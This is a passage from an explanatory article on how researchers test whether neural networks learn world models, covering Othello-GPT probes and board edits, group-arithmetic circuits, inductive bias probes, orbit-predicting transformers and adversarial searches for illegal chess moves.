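The score is 1 exactly when *Z* and *Z*′ determine each other, so the random codes for the 16 squares would get a score of 1. Schlesinger and colleagues prove that a score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient.

Their experiments on all 65,536 four-by-four-pixel black-and-white images show the same thing. Randomly relabelling a filter's outputs left its score at 1. The raw images, with no filter, also scored 1, even when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Each image was unique, so it identified whichever image it was paired with.

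The measure detects layers that lose information unevenly, merging two inputs but not their transformed copies. For example, a filter that responds only to left–right changes in brightness scored 0.20 for a quarter turn. A low score rules out equivariance, but a layer can score high just by preserving its input.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that produce similar activity still do so after the transformation. CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling of the activity, so it comes closer to requiring a simple *T*. Random relabelling cut CKA from 1 to 0.04. But CKA can miss small errors. It stayed at about 0.999 in the experiment where interpolation and thinning caused equivariance errors of 13% to 22%.

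### The colour symmetry inside an Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the network now known as Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists contain only the names of squares, with no colours or board. The researchers tested whether the network still tracked the board by training probes, small classifiers that read a property from the network's internal activity. Nonlinear probes recovered the board well, but linear ones did poorly.

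Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes had been trained to detect a different property. The table shows accuracy at one of the later layers.

| Probe | What it reads for each square | Accuracy |
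|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear | black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | current player's, opponent's or empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on Black's turn or to the opponent on White's turn. No weighted sum of "the disc belongs to the current player" and "it is Black's turn" can express this condition. A linear probe that recognized empty squares but guessed the colours of discs would be right about 75% of the time on a half-full board, which is close to the figure in the first row.

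Swapping the colours and the turn leaves this encoding unchanged, so it has one of Othello's symmetries. An output test could hardly have found this symmetry, because the input doesn't mention colours and the swapped position almost never occurs in a legal game. The number of discs determines whose turn it is unless a player has had to pass.

But a network that had learned NoMidFlip could use the same encoding, so finding the board inside a network doesn't show which rules the network applies to it. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on pairs of games and found that the internal directions representing the board in Othello also worked for editing the board in the variants, nearly as well as the variants' own directions. This was true even for a game in which enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour.

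Chawla and colleagues also give a good example of a simple *T*. They trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled square names. They then fitted a single rotation of the network's 512 internal numbers on one set of games and applied it to others. Rotating these numbers at any layer but the last made the network predict the corresponding moves in the other notation almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than random guesses.

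Comparing the directions without this causal test would have been less convincing. The best rotation raised the similarity between the two sets of board directions from 0.03 to 0.98, but it also raised the similarity of randomly shuffled directions to 0.68.

### Networks that learn group arithmetic

In group arithmetic, the input is two members of a finite group and the correct output is the result of combining them. One such task is addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes how a network does this by placing each number *a* on a circle at an angle ω*a*. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle and combines two numbers with identities such as

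cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct, and adds up the scores for several values of ω. A 12-hour clock works the same way. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The total, 420 degrees, is the same position as 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

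Adding *b* rotates the code for every *a* by the same angle, so this *T* is both linear and shared. For other groups, *A Toy Model of Universality* finds that matrices replace the angles, and the network's activity contains the product of the two inputs' matrices. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of why training leads to such codes.

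Finding the symmetry did not reveal the mechanism in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which examined a network that combined rearrangements of five or six objects. Neurons that seemed to specialize in one matrix representation were responding to particular subsets of the group of rearrangements, and the network used related subsets called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that send the first object to third place form a coset. If one rearrangement sends the first object to third place, and the next sends whatever is third to fifth place, then together they send the first object to fifth place, which can be worked out without matrices. The researchers became confident of this account only after causal experiments, and they warn that an observed circuit is a theory until someone tests it.

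### Editing the board

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Nanda and colleagues changed the colour of a disc on that board by adding the probe's direction to the network's activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

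Edits like these can detect a network that stores a correct, symmetric board but doesn't use it. They could also distinguish Othello from NoMidFlip. A tester could edit the board to contain a line of three discs, let a player enclose it, and check whether the middle disc changes colour.

One difficulty is that the edits have to cover several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activity to scratch paper on which some layers build up the board while others are already using it. A second difficulty is that the board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it uses a shortcut. Even so, editing the board in late positions changed the predictions as expected.

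### One algorithm or many local rules?

Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT computes the board with a coherent algorithm. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence of many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Lin and colleagues also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For three quarters of them, they found a single neuron in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly, alone or as part of a group.

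Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* and found that short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the matching move fell almost to zero in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what the rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction.

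Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post replied that a general algorithm might look just like a collection of local rules when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program that loops over the board also runs a long series of local checks. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. If a short description generates all the local rules, it may be fair to call them an algorithm. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) reports mild evidence against the local-rules account, but also had to abandon a theory of how the network computes which discs change colour.

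Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The agreement shows that the original result was not a fluke of one network, but a collection of local rules could also produce such features.

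A complete and correct collection of local rules would make the same predictions as a general algorithm, so no output test could separate the two. In practice, the collection may have gaps. Symmetry could help find them, because the board's eight rotations and reflections group the 1,036 patterns into at least 130 orbits. If the network recognized a pattern on one edge but not its mirror image on another, it would probably have learned the two separately.

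Gaps seem to matter late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. They divided these moves into those on occupied squares, those that enclose nothing, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes could tell the three kinds apart. Unlike a symmetry test, this shows which rule a network is breaking, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the activity they measured causes the errors.

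### What a network learns from a few new examples

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests how a network generalizes, without looking at its internal activity. For a game such as Othello, it works as follows.

1. Give each board position a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on a few move lists and the labels of the positions they lead to.
3. Record its predictions for other move lists.
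4. Repeat with new random labels.

If the network treats the board as the state of the game, two move lists that lead to the same position should always get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different positions should often get different predictions. The first requirement resembles an invariance test, and the second resembles a sensitivity test. On both scales in the table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

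| Transformer | Same position, same prediction | Different positions, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First trained to predict Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict moves did not improve the first score and lowered the second. The networks tended to merge positions that have the same legal moves. Predicting the next move never requires telling such positions apart. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

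This is consistent with the accurate linear probes, because a network can encode the board in a form that a probe can read without using it for new tasks. The linear probes needed around 100,000 examples to converge, while the inductive bias probe shows what a network uses when it has only a few.

For planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues used functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities instead of random labels. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly often gave similar outputs for very different states. The same transformer's predicted forces led to five strange formulas, all of which would pass a rotation test. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that received the true state. The formula search then returned Newton's law for every sample, so the search method did not cause the strange formulas.

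### Kepler or Newton?

The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained fitted ellipses to long records of past positions, as Kepler did, and learned Newtonian forces only when they received just two positions. Liu and colleagues also replaced the bins with plain coordinates, although fewer bins would have helped too. In a simplified test, keeping the map equally good after doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much training data.

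Plain coordinates created a new problem. When the network fed its predictions back in, small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more stable.

To see why having only two positions favours forces, write Δ for the time between positions and *a* for the acceleration:

*x*(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ) + *a*Δ²

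The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network only has to supply the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read each quantity from the network, measured by R².

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
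| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so a sufficiently flexible probe could recover either one from either network. As with *T*, only the simplicity of the readout distinguishes the two networks. Even a linear probe reaches an R² of about 0.9 for the quantity that the network supposedly does not use, so a high R² without a comparison does not show that a network uses a quantity.

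A more direct behavioural test would be to give a planet a sudden push. A few steps later, a network that computes forces from two positions should follow the new orbit, while a network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Rotation tests can't distinguish the two networks, because both methods work equally well in every direction.

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal, but they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law determines acceleration. A scientist studying an unknown law would not know how much history to allow.

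### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for cases where networks trained on lists of chess moves break the rules. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence that leaves at least one legal move, so one illegal move shows that a network is not sound.

They trained 24 networks. Those with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. If errors were independent, a network that made 75 moves per game would make at least one illegal move in 1.5% to 17% of games.

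The strongest attack plays White against the network and makes only legal moves. At each turn, it chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each attack started from 1,000 openings in the training data. The table shows how often two of the networks eventually made an illegal move.

| Training data | Random opponent | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
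| 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 11% | 38–39% |

The network trained on human games looked safer mainly because it kept to familiar positions. When the researchers began games with random legal moves, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after 10 moves by each player and 86% after 30. None of the 24 networks was sound. Many also failed abruptly once a game became longer than any in training, although the rules for moving pieces don't depend on a game's length.

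Soundness only requires a network to choose a legal move each time, so a network that never castles can be perfectly sound. Failing to find an illegal move doesn't prove that a network is sound, since a stronger attack might find one.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board their probes read plays little part in most of the networks' predictions. Attacks designed to confuse the probe were weak. In the networks with the most data, at least 80% of the illegal moves these attacks produced were also illegal on the board the probe read. This seems to conflict with the Othello edits, but the chess probes read only the last layer. A network may have finished using its board by then, so earlier layers could still rely on it.

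### Access and knowledge

A symmetry test needs only outputs and a known symmetry. The alternatives require more, as does gradient alignment.

| Method | Wrong models it can catch that pass a symmetry test | Access | Knowledge of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a simple *T* to hidden layers | those that handle each orientation separately | internal activity | the symmetry |
| Edit the internal state | those that ignore their own board or apply the wrong rule to it | reading and changing internal activity | the true states, and the rules for checking the result |
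| Inductive bias probe | those that merge different states or split identical ones | further training | a way to calculate the true state |
| Adversarial sequences | those that break a rule in unusual situations | output probabilities | a way to check whether an output is legal |

Adversarial search can work with incomplete knowledge of the rules. A tester who knows only that two chess pieces can't share a square can still search for violations of that rule, provided the moves leading up to them are legal. The search also doesn't require judging which moves are good, so people can use it on systems that play far better than they do.
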